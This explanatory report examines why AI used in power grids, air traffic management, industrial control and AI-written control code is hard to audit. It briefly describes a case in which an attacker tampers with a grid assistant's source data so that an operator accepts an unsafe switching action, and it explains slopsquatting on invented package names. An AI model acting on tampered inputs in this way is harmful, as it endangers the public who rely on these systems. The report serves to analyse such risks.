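# Why AI systems that influence critical infrastructure decisions are hard to audit

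## What does it mean for AI to influence an infrastructure decision, and what would an audit have to show?

The companies and public bodies that run power grids, waterworks, railways and factories use AI to forecast demand, spot failing equipment, sort alarms and advise the staff on shift. Some also let it change settings. An audit is a check of a system or decision against a stated standard, done by someone who isn't responsible for it and using evidence that others can check. When a decision goes wrong, the audit has to show what the AI contributed, whether the decision was sound at the time, and whether the same thing could happen again. Engineers already do this for older control equipment, but AI makes parts of the work much harder.

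### Infrastructure and the equipment that runs it

Critical infrastructure means systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. The US government groups these systems into sixteen sectors, including energy, water, transport, communications and healthcare. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its 2023 guide to securing industrial equipment that private companies own and operate many of these systems, and that an incident in one can spread to others that depend on it.

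Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, while information technology (IT) handles the records, email and accounts of the business. The two increasingly share networks and operating systems, but a plant often cannot reboot a controller the way an office can usually reboot a server, because doing so would stop the process. According to NIST, OT operators keep components for 10 to 15 years (three to five is typical in IT), usually depend on a single vendor for support, and often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. These constraints make auditing harder, because operators will not shut down a live substation for an experiment, and the people who best understand the equipment may work for the company that sold it.

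Most OT is built around control loops. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve or a circuit breaker makes the correction. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. Supervisory control software oversees these loops by gathering readings from many sites into a control room, displaying them to operators and sending commands back. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. Some devices, such as the protective relays that guard power lines and transformers, have their own local programming and can act without an instruction from the control centre.

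Engineers often sort this equipment using the Purdue model, whose numbered levels run from the physical process up to the head office. The table lists the levels with examples of established and potential AI uses from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies.

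| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervisory control of one process, with operator displays | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, with databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
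| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and software agents for planning, analysis and paperwork |

CISA notes that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the operator has exported from lower levels. NIST advises operators to set firewalls so that a device at level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at levels 0 to 2. But a program on the business network can still influence a breaker at level 0, without sending it a command, if it displays a recommendation and an operator acts on it.

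### Four ways to influence a decision

The definition of AI in US law, which CISA adopts, covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This wording includes three of the ways AI can influence an infrastructure decision but omits a fourth.

AI can influence a decision by supplying information, such as a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand or a ranked list of alarms. The operator still decides, but partly on the basis of what the model produced. This influence is easy to overlook because it can work by omission. An operator may never get to the alarm that the model ranked fortieth, and there is no recommendation for anyone to examine afterwards.

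AI can also recommend an action, which a human then accepts or refuses. CISA suggests that operators put such recommendations through their existing procedures for approving changes. This suits a maintenance schedule better than a control room during a disturbance, when the operator may have only minutes to decide.

In other installations, engineers set a range and the AI changes settings within it without approval for each change. The human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses the range. CISA urges caution with this arrangement because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

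AI can also influence a decision by writing the control software that carries it out. Suppose an engineer asks a coding tool for a piece of control logic, tests it and loads it onto a PLC. Months later, the PLC follows that program and closes a valve at the wrong moment. No AI is running in the plant, so an auditor who searches for one will find nothing. The engineer may also not have recorded using the tool. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, uses the term "shadow AI" for AI that staff use without approval or documentation, and gives code generation and troubleshooting as examples.

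A single product may do several of these things, and the boundaries between them depend as much on how operators use the product as on how it was designed. If operators accept its advice every time, the product is close to acting automatically, even if it is documented as advisory.

### Five questions for an audit

Whatever form the influence took, an audit of a decision has to answer five questions:

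1. What happened?
2. Why?
3. Would the outcome have differed without the AI?
4. Did the decision meet the standard?
5. Could it recur?

An overcurrent relay shows what good answers look like. This device opens a circuit breaker when the current on a line stays above a setting for a set time. Suppose the setting is 600 amperes and the delay is half a second. (All figures here are invented, and many real relays use a curve that shortens the delay as the current rises.) If I(s) is the current at moment s, the relay trips at the first time t for which

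I(s) > 600 A for every s from t − 0.5 seconds to t.

One evening the relay trips and a town loses power. From the relay's own record and a nearby disturbance recorder, an engineer can see that the current passed 600 amperes at 18:42:07.1 and held at about 640, and that the relay sent its trip command at 18:42:07.6. These records are enough to establish both what happened and why the relay tripped, because its rule has no other inputs.

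To find out whether the relay made a difference, the engineer applies the rule to the recorded current again with a different setting. With a setting of 700 amperes, the relay would not have tripped. This doesn't show what the line would have done next. It might have carried 640 amperes safely for an hour or sagged into a tree. To answer that, the engineer has to simulate the network. The result is somewhat uncertain, but the physics is well understood and a second engineer can repeat the calculation.

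The question about the standard has two parts, whether the relay operated as set and whether the setting was right. The relay operated exactly as set. To judge whether 600 amperes was the right setting for that line, the engineer considers the line's rating and whether there was a short circuit or only heavy load. The same current and setting will produce the same trip again, so the owner can search its records for other relays with the same mistake.

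In North America this is a legal duty with deadlines. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* (2022), a reliability standard cited here in the version mandatory in British Columbia, gives the owner of a breaker 120 days after such an operation to determine whether its protection equipment misoperated. Equipment misoperates if it fails to operate, operates slowly or operates when it should not. Acceptable evidence includes analyses of the sequence of events, the relay's own indicators, disturbance recordings and test results. Once the owner identifies a cause, it has 60 days either to write a corrective plan and assess whether the plan applies to its equipment elsewhere, or to declare why corrective action would not help or is beyond its control. Giffin (2024), in *NSRF*, a briefing from the regional reliability body in Texas, gives the same deadlines for US owners.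 Because the owner carries out the first investigation itself, the audit in the strict sense happens when the regulator examines the dated evidence, which the owner must keep for at least twelve months.

In a 2011 letter reproduced in the standard, NERC's then president wrote that misoperations of relays or automatic controls had helped spread nearly all major system failures, except perhaps those caused by bad weather. He wrote that internal faults were rare and that the usual causes were wrong settings, poor coordination with other devices, weak maintenance and testing, and lost communications or power. An engineer can look up or test each of these causes, so people can audit relays even though relays are not especially reliable.

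The comparison makes older technology look easier to audit than it can be. A relay does one small thing, but a large conventional control program may run to many thousands of lines that no single person fully understands. Some of the problems described below apply to auditing any complicated software.

### The control-room assistant

Ten minutes earlier in the same invented evening, a storm has knocked out one of the lines that feed the town, and more than a hundred alarms reach the control room in two minutes. The grid operator has an AI assistant for such moments, bought from a vendor that built it on a general-purpose large language model, which produces text from patterns learned in a huge body of other text. The assistant takes in the alarms, the company's switching procedures and notes on the grid's layout, then recommends closing a breaker to move the town's load onto a second line.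 A certified human operator reads the recommendation, agrees and closes the breaker. The second line now carries 640 amperes, and its relay trips.

Thapa and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an attacker tampers with one of the assistant's sources and a tired operator accepts an unsafe switching action because it looks consistent with procedure. The invented case could happen without an attacker. The assistant may have overlooked the relay's setting or never received it. It may also have given reasonable advice based on the information it had, in which case the fault lies with whoever set the relay at 600 amperes.

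The relay's part in the evening is still clear, but the recommendation that loaded the line is much harder to explain because of the model, the organisations around it and the connected system in which it works. These three sources of difficulty are worth separating because progress on one does little for the others. Even if researchers could read the model as easily as a relay setting, an auditor would still be stuck if nobody had kept the model's inputs.

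The model is the main obstacle to finding out why the assistant recommended closing the breaker. A relay acts on a numerical setting that anyone can look up, but a language model has no setting for "close this breaker". CISA states that such systems often operate opaquely, and treats it as an open question whether the available tools for explaining their outputs are good enough for operational technology (OT). An auditor can repeat a relay's calculation, but running the assistant again may produce a different response to the same input, because developers usually build some randomness into language models. If 70 replays out of 100 recommend closing the breaker, the auditor learns how often the advice appears under those conditions, but not what produced it that evening. The assistant can print a rationale, but the auditor would need separate grounds for believing it, because the rationale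 is also an output of the model.

Other gaps come from the organisations. It is easy to establish what happened at the breaker, because the supervisory system logs every switching command. For the assistant, it depends on whether somebody arranged to keep the alarms it received, the documents it drew on, the version of the model and the exact words on the operator's screen. CISA recommends logging inputs and outputs with timestamps. The vendor may hold part of that record, and the company that supplies the vendor's model may hold another part. Relays can have divided ownership too, and NERC's rule requires an owner who suspects a misoperation but has not traced it to its own equipment to notify the co-owners, who then have a deadline of their own. For AI products, CISA can only advise buyers to seek such disclosure from vendors, including notice when a vendor finds signs that its AI can give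 improper advice.

An audit also needs a standard, which the organisation has to supply. An auditor can check the operator's action against the switching procedure, but it is harder to say what standard the assistant's advice should have met. The grid operator needs to have written down, before the storm, requirements such as whether the assistant must consult relay settings before it recommends a load transfer and how often it may be wrong. Otherwise the auditor has nothing to measure the advice against. General AI standards offer limited help because, as CISA observes, the international ones broadly assume an IT setting.

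It is hard to establish whether the assistant changed the outcome because the operator is part of the connected system. The auditor has to work out what she would have done without the recommendation, and then how the grid would have responded. Engineers can simulate the grid, as they did for the relay, but nobody can simulate the operator with similar confidence. She may have been about to close the same breaker anyway, and knowing that the town lost power may have affected her memory of her reasoning.

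It is hard to establish whether the fault could recur for a similar reason. The owner of a badly set relay can correct it and look for others like it. But other companies may use the same assistant, or share its vendor, underlying model or both, and the same flaw would lead to different mistakes on their grids. One flaw could therefore affect several companies at once (a common-mode failure), or a single bad switching action could overload one neighbouring grid after another (a cascading failure). The grid operator investigating the storm can examine only its own control room and logs, so it cannot tell whether the fault has already appeared elsewhere.

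## Where is AI already used in running infrastructure, and how much authority does it have?

By November 2026, AI was producing forecasts for the Texas grid operator and suggesting routes and schedules to all 22 US centres that handle high-altitude air traffic. In both cases, people decide what to do with the output. Companies have also let AI control equipment directly, and the best-known examples are a chemical plant and the cooling systems of data centres. The cases below range from AI that only gives staff information to AI that operates valves itself.

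### Forecasts on the Texas grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load and serves more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review of its own plans and practice, describes two forecasting tools it built in-house. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers, such as bitcoin mines, that can cut their consumption at short notice. Both tools update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead, in five-minute intervals for the first two hours.

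Neither tool sends commands or proposes actions for anyone to approve. Staff see the forecasts in a web tool for analysing problems in the electricity market. A forecast can still affect a decision. For example, if staff expect the batteries to be nearly empty by evening, they may arrange for more generation in the afternoon. To audit that decision, someone would need the forecast that staff saw in the afternoon, but several newer ones would have replaced it by evening.

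The auditor would also need to know which forecast the staff relied on. ERCOT averages seven machine-learning models, and in some extreme weather it adds a separate forecast from a neural network. So on the days when a mistake would do the most harm, staff may have two forecasts from different methods.

ERCOT is also developing a tool to find mistaken prices in its real-time market. It traced most of these mistakes to wrong data going into its dispatch software, which decides how much each power plant should produce. ERCOT says the new tool finds causes faster than its existing method in early tests, but gives no figure. The existing method, which uses fixed rules and no AI, is a poor benchmark because some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

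ERCOT suggests that language models could one day advise operators on emergency actions such as load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. It says adoption has been slow partly because the outputs are hard to explain. Its data are also incomplete and scattered across departments, and few of its staff have training in machine learning. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, was similarly cautious nine months earlier. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports on PJM's experiments and concludes that the technology has enormous potential that will take time to realise.

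### Advice to air traffic managers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, has gone further and put AI advice into daily use through a tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict congestion, and then recommends changes to schedules and routes. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis) reports that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not the generative kind that writes text.

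The supplier is Air Space Intelligence, a fairly small company that had made software for airline dispatchers. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract in June, describes two linked products. One will become the technical backbone of the FAA's national command centre, and the other, SMART, will use its data. The contract is worth $875 million over twelve years. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were wary of the company's earlier software at first. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of the airline recalls that it took a while to convince them that the software was only an aid to their decisions.

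SMART cannot change a flight by itself. FAA specialists in Washington examine its output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them on to control facilities. Managers at each facility decide whether to follow them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers are in charge. They are in charge of keeping aircraft separated, but by Ryan's account local managers accept or refuse SMART's recommendations, so a controller may receive traffic that someone else has already rearranged. To reconstruct one of these decisions, an auditor would need to know what SMART recommended, what the specialists in Washington changed or held back, and what the local manager knew when accepting the recommendation.

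SMART began operating around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. The FAA then added its centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, according to a Russian trade report, *ИИ-система за $875 млн будет помогать управлять воздушным движением* (2026). On 10 November, the FAA announced the extension of SMART to all 22 centres.

With that announcement the FAA published its first results, reporting that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since September and saved an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is three to four flights a day, out of tens of thousands nationwide, and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The figures may be right, but press accounts of the announcement don't give the FAA's baseline for comparison, and a dispatcher or traffic manager might have found some of the shorter routes anyway. The accounts also don't give the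 number of recommendations that managers refused, which would help show whether the human review makes a difference. The FAA's only example was an unidentified cargo flight to Dallas–Fort Worth.

Officials and lawmakers disagree about how well the FAA tested SMART before extending it. Officials told Davis that they had carried out phased testing, staff training and assessments. But CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that a group of House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had validated the system. They asked for the data by 30 November, and the FAA said it would reply directly. In October, lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. The national extension came 50 days after the launch, so if the 90 days began at the launch, the FAA expanded SMART before the evaluation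 was over.

The air traffic controllers' union said it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing SMART, and so could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

It is also unclear what standard SMART should meet. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. But the FAA's one-page fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says controllers keep aircraft safely separated and that SMART "helps them do that". An auditor could judge a scheduling tool by the minutes and fuel it saves, but for a safety aid would want evidence about conflicts between aircraft and about controllers' workload, and the FAA's published figures cover neither.

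MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that in October lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out whether the FAA has set measurable standards for SMART's safety and reliability. They also worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. That term usually refers to text generators and fits a predictive system poorly, though such a system can still make bad forecasts. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor to the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

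### A language model for the grid control room

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is building a real counterpart to the control-room assistant in the invented storm. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report funded by the US Department of Energy, introduces the tool, called eGridGPT, which is meant for the people who operate power grids. It joins a language model to a digital twin, a computer simulation of a particular grid. The language model interprets the operator's question and the alarms, and the simulation calculates what a proposed action would do to the grid.

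A language model on its own can produce a plausible switching plan that would overload a line. In this design, simulating the plan should reveal the overload, provided the simulated grid matches the real one. An auditor could also rerun the simulation, even if nobody could explain why the model proposed the plan.

*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) presents an alarm tool based on this work. In its example, an operator notices something odd and asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports that measurements from several substations have stopped and offers to restart the communication link. It next offers to recalculate the power flows, and then to change generator output because the grid's frequency is falling. The operator answers yes or no to each offer. Finally, the tool warns that an energy emergency is possible and provides the relevant NERC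 procedure.

The three offers look alike on the screen but have very different consequences. Recalculating the flows changes nothing on the grid, and the operator can ignore the result. Changing generator output affects the physical system within seconds or minutes. An operator who has just accepted two harmless offers may give the third less thought than it needs. A record of her pressing "yes" would show that she approved the change, but not how carefully she considered it.

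The tool is not yet an example of AI running a grid, since Kroposki names no utility that has put it into service. He wants it to handle 1,000 alarms an hour and 1,000 simulated scenarios in 30 minutes, but he gives no accuracy rate or comparison with operators working alone. Choi and colleagues call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight. People from several grid operators and NERC reviewed their report, but the report states that this was not an endorsement.

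The laboratory's longer-term plans give the system more authority. Kroposki describes the next step as a fully automated combination of eGridGPT and the digital twin, and his list of future control-room functions includes automation "especially in emergency condition". Operators most need help in an emergency, but that is also when the grid is least likely to resemble the data that developers used to build and test the system.

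According to Kroposki, NERC's security rules do not currently allow cloud services for this kind of work, so the laboratory wants eGridGPT to run on the grid operator's own computers. Running it locally could help an auditor, because the operator can keep an exact copy of the model that gave the advice. SMART, by contrast, is cloud-based, and an operator generally depends on the supplier to keep old versions of a cloud service.

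### When AI changes the settings itself

Google's data centres show how the same kind of AI system can move from advice to action. In 2016, Google began using AI from its sister company DeepMind to recommend settings for the equipment that cools the computers. Staff checked the recommendations and applied them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that staff found this too much work and asked whether they could get the energy savings without applying each change by hand.

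In the version that followed, the AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses the settings it predicts will use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Nobody approves each change, but staff can take back control at any time. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30%, a figure that comes from the company that built the system and benefits from it.

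A chemical plant in Japan gave AI control of a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Conventional controllers had failed to manage the column, and experienced staff had been adjusting its valves by hand. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control equipment, supplied a system based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions work best. The system controlled the column for 35 days in early 2022. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in March 2023 after almost a year of trials, and the two companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

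When an AI controls equipment within a preset range, people make the main decisions beforehand. An audit of one bad valve movement would therefore have to examine goals and limits set months earlier by engineers who may have since left. But the record of what the AI did should be better than for an AI that only gives advice, because the control system can log every command and the AI's output moves the valve without an operator deciding whether to follow it.

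### Why operators want it

Grid operators receive more information than they can read. At the rate Kroposki gives, an alarm arrives every 3.6 seconds, too fast for anyone to investigate each one. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, cited data overload and operators' growing mental load when it described its working group's study of AI in grid operations. In aviation, the FAA says controllers often have to consult numerous screens and spreadsheets to find information on weather and airport capacity.

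Speed is another reason. ERCOT limits how many possible failures it studies in real time because the calculations take too long, and it hopes that machine learning will let it study more. If it does, the AI's approximate answers for those additional failures should be compared with having no answers, which favours the AI more than a comparison with full calculations would.

Staff shortages also make AI attractive, although it may not relieve them. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing, and many controllers work mandatory overtime. But Dave Riley, a retired controller, told WWNO he doubted SMART would do much about the shortage. Better schedules may spread traffic more evenly, but controllers still have to keep aircraft apart.

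The clearest measurements of benefit come from the two systems that act directly. Engineers can meter the energy or steam that a plant uses under AI control and compare it with earlier operation. The benefit of advice is harder to measure because it depends on what the person would have done without the advice. The published case for advisory systems is therefore weaker than the case for automatic ones, even though an advisory system may be safer.

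### Why nobody has a complete count

Surveys of AI adoption provide little information about where AI is used in running infrastructure or how much authority it has. Rockwell Automation, which sells control equipment and software to factories, surveyed more than 1,500 manufacturers in 17 countries for its 2025 *State of Smart Manufacturing Report*. It found that 95% had invested in AI or planned to within five years. Rockwell has an interest in a high number, and the figure combines firms that have invested with firms that only plan to. It also doesn't distinguish between a manufacturer that bought a writing assistant for its sales office and one that gave an algorithm control of a furnace.

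Descriptions of the power industry are just as hard to compare. Utility Dive quotes Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, saying that once-sceptical utility executives are now using AI, drones and cloud computing in innovative projects. Choi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many utilities avoided AI because of the expertise, data and computing it required. Both accounts can be true if most of the projects are small or far from the control room. ERCOT lists its price-checking tool under current uses but describes it as still in development, so two careful readers could count its AI uses differently.

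A more useful survey would cover each system separately and record whether its output goes to a screen or to a controller, who can reject that output, and how often they do.

Even that survey would miss shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Suppose a technician at a waterworks can't work out why a pump keeps stopping. He describes the fault to a public chatbot on his phone and follows its suggestion to lengthen a delay setting, and the pump runs. The maintenance log records the new setting, but the company's purchasing records, software lists and network traffic show no sign of the chatbot. If the longer delay later lets the pump overheat, an investigator will probably assume the setting was the technician's own idea.

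An inventory built from contracts and approved software misses this, because the AI was never part of the company's equipment. Asking staff helps only if they remember using it and feel safe admitting it. Banning AI tools without offering an approved alternative may make the problem worse, because employees who find them useful then have a reason to keep quiet. Such an inventory can also miss AI-written control code.

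## How does AI enter infrastructure through software and engineering tools?

A water utility that has never bought an AI product can still run code that an AI wrote. Programmers use coding assistants on the open-source libraries and commercial products that utilities install, and some control engineers now use similar tools to program PLCs. An investigator can often trace a faulty line of code to the person who submitted it, but it is harder to find out whether an AI wrote it.

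### One change, from suggestion to water tank

In a hypothetical example, an open-source library, which is code that anyone may reuse, reads measurements from water-level sensors. A contributor asks a coding assistant to stop the library from crashing when a sensor briefly drops out. The assistant suggests a few lines that repeat the last good reading until a new one arrives. The contributor unplugs a sensor for two seconds, sees no crash and submits the lines as a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the main code. A second volunteer approves it, and the project publishes version 2.4.

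A vendor of pump-control software adopts version 2.4 in a routine update, and a water utility installs the vendor's next release. Eleven months later, a level sensor in one of the utility's tanks fails permanently. The software keeps reporting that the tank is half full, so the pump keeps running until the tank overflows.

| Step | Record that normally survives | Does it show AI involvement? |
|---|---|---|
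| The assistant suggests the lines | Session history, on the contributor's computer or with the tool's supplier | Yes, if anyone kept it |
| The contributor submits them and a volunteer approves | The exact lines, both names, the dates and any comments | Only if the contributor or the tool added a label |
| The project publishes version 2.4 | A version number and a summary of changes | Usually not |
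| The vendor builds its product | The vendor's list of libraries and its test results | No |
| The utility installs the release | Product version, date and change approval | No |

The utility can work backwards through most of these records. Its own log gives the product version, the vendor can look up the library version, and the library's public history shows which lines repeat old readings. If the vendor cooperates, that is enough to explain the overflow and correct the code.

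The fix is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. The AI's role matters more for judging whether the fault could recur, because the same assistant may have suggested the same shortcut to programmers working on gas meters or railway signals, whose code has no connection to this library. It also matters when companies argue over responsibility, as in the public dispute over whether Amazon's coding tool Kiro caused a cloud outage.

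Labels reveal only part of the AI use in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. The real share could be much higher, because a programmer who copies a suggestion from a chat window may leave no trace.

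### How much code AI writes

Google and Anthropic report far higher shares for their own code. In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Pichai (2026) reported that 75% of new Google code was generated by AI and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a share of more than 80% for May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

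Both companies sell coding tools, and no outsider has published a check of either figure. The figures are also hard to compare because Anthropic counts lines merged into its production code, while Pichai's announcement doesn't give a unit of measurement. Anthropic admits that its method of attributing lines to its model, Claude, has gaps. Its leaders have also quoted 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experiments. None of these figures describes a company that makes pump controllers or protective relays.

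By October, Pichai was calling the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI influenced every part of the code that Google touched, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. An investigator at such a company would learn very little from an "AI helped" label, since almost every change would carry it. A more useful label would distinguish code that an engineer designed and an AI typed from code that an AI designed and an engineer only approved.

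### Why flat revert rates are only partly reassuring

During code review, someone might have asked what the water-level library would do if a sensor never came back. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI changed code review at an unnamed, mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

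The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The headline figure uses the 564 developers active in at least three months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31. AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted AI produced 1.46 times as much as before.

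Human reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, whose total number grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% review rate and the 3.1-fold growth are measured from the same starting period, the number of changes that no second person reviewed rose about ninefold.

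Even so, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which counts against the worry that lighter human review would quickly fill the product with broken code. Google reports a similar result in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. In the first four weeks of a new AI system called Argon, its engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer. Mint points out that these figures don't establish that AI caused the improvement or that it will last.

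Automated reviewers may catch much of what people used to catch. Anthropic ran its AI reviewer over old code changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is useful, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

Revert rates are also a limited measure of quality, because they count only faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The fault in the water-level library stayed hidden for eleven months, until a sensor failed permanently. Thousands of customers may use every part of a web product within days, but some control code runs only in an emergency. A flat revert rate is therefore weaker evidence that quality has held steady in control software than in the kind of product this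 company sells.

Lighter review also leaves an auditor less evidence to examine, even if the code is good. About half of the company's pull requests received a human approval with no comment. Like the grid operator's "yes" to the alarm tool, such an approval doesn't show how carefully anyone looked. An AI reviewer at least tends to leave written comments, but an auditor would need evidence of how often it misses faults before relying on those comments.

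Studies of open-source projects disagree about how much review AI-assisted changes receive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without explicit review. People who did not own the code submitted 67.5% of them, and those with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. In the study of 224 organisations, the review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

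### AI-written programs for PLCs

When AI writes the PLC program itself, the engineer describes what the controller should do, such as starting a second pump if the water level stays below two metres for ten seconds. The tool then produces a program in Structured Text, a standard language for PLCs. The PLC runs this program in repeated scans, often many times a second. In each scan, it reads its inputs, works through the program and updates its outputs.

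*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the robot maker KUKA has built into its engineering software. The tool first looks up the names and connections in the plant's existing project so that the new code fits. After writing the program, it uses a checklist to review it against the requirement, compiles it (translates it into a form the machine can run) and runs a test copy with artificial inputs. Any later edit cancels the earlier passes. Before delivery, the tool confirms that the file matches the version it last compiled, so an auditor can see that the test results belong to the delivered code.

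The test results are moderate. The tool passed an average of 72.6% of 117 stand-alone tasks across seven language models, but a program could pass while violating up to a fifth of the properties checked. On 65 tasks set inside existing plant projects, the programs scored an average of 52.2 out of 100 for how closely their behaviour matched that of reference programs. Engineers found defects in the answer keys for 43 of the 117 stand-alone tasks in the original test set, which made it unreliable. Tu and colleagues, many of whom work for KUKA or the appliance maker Midea, also cite internal reports that the tool cuts development time by 45%.

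In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written programs more strictly on 301 tasks, running each one alongside a reference program with the same inputs and comparing every output after every scan. Across eight language models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of those that compiled was wrong. When the models wrote code directly, without extra tools, GPT-5.5 did best at 84%, while the older GPT-4o managed 73%. The models succeeded on 87% of tasks whose reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but on only 49% of those with more than 80.

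One of the failures involved a shift register, a row of stored bits that each move along one place when triggered. A factory might use one to track which of four positions on a conveyor hold a box. In this test all four bits were 1, and the program had to move them along and bring in a 0, giving 0111. GPT-4o's program updated the first bit first, then copied that new value into the second, third and fourth, giving 0000. On the conveyor, the controller would have recorded no boxes when there were three. Two scans later a reset set all the bits to 0 anyway, so the program's final output was correct.

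Many tests would miss an error like this. When Chen and colleagues rechecked 157 programs that had failed the full comparison, they missed 34 of the failures by checking only every fifth scan and 98 by checking only the last. A plant that logs its PLC outputs once a second could have the same problem after an accident, because a wrong output lasting a few hundredths of a second may open a valve without appearing in the log.

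Extra checks reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues had a model write tests, then produce five programs and keep the one that did best on the tests. This raised the success rate from 75% to 83%. Because one model wrote both the tests and the code, the same misreading of the requirement could appear in both. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o, and six of the 75 programs its checks accepted failed the full comparison.

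These results show that successful compilation is poor evidence that a program works. The rates describe code straight from the tool, which an engineer would normally test before loading it onto a PLC. Chen and colleagues did not give the same tasks to human programmers, so the results don't show that AI-written control code is worse than human-written code.

*Trace2ST* (2026) tests a different use, rebuilding a PLC program from recordings of its inputs and outputs, which could help a plant that has lost the original. The AI proposes a program, a test harness replays the recordings through it, and the AI gets up to three checks to correct mismatches. The researchers then score the result on recordings the AI had no access to, running it in a software interpreter rather than on a physical PLC. If the recordings don't include a rare event, such as an emergency shutdown, a rebuilt program could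 match them perfectly and still handle that event wrongly.

### Packages that do not exist

Coding assistants also influence which outside software a product includes. Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made code downloaded from a public registry with a single command. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Trying to install it usually fails harmlessly, but anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find out which names the models invent and publish malware under them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

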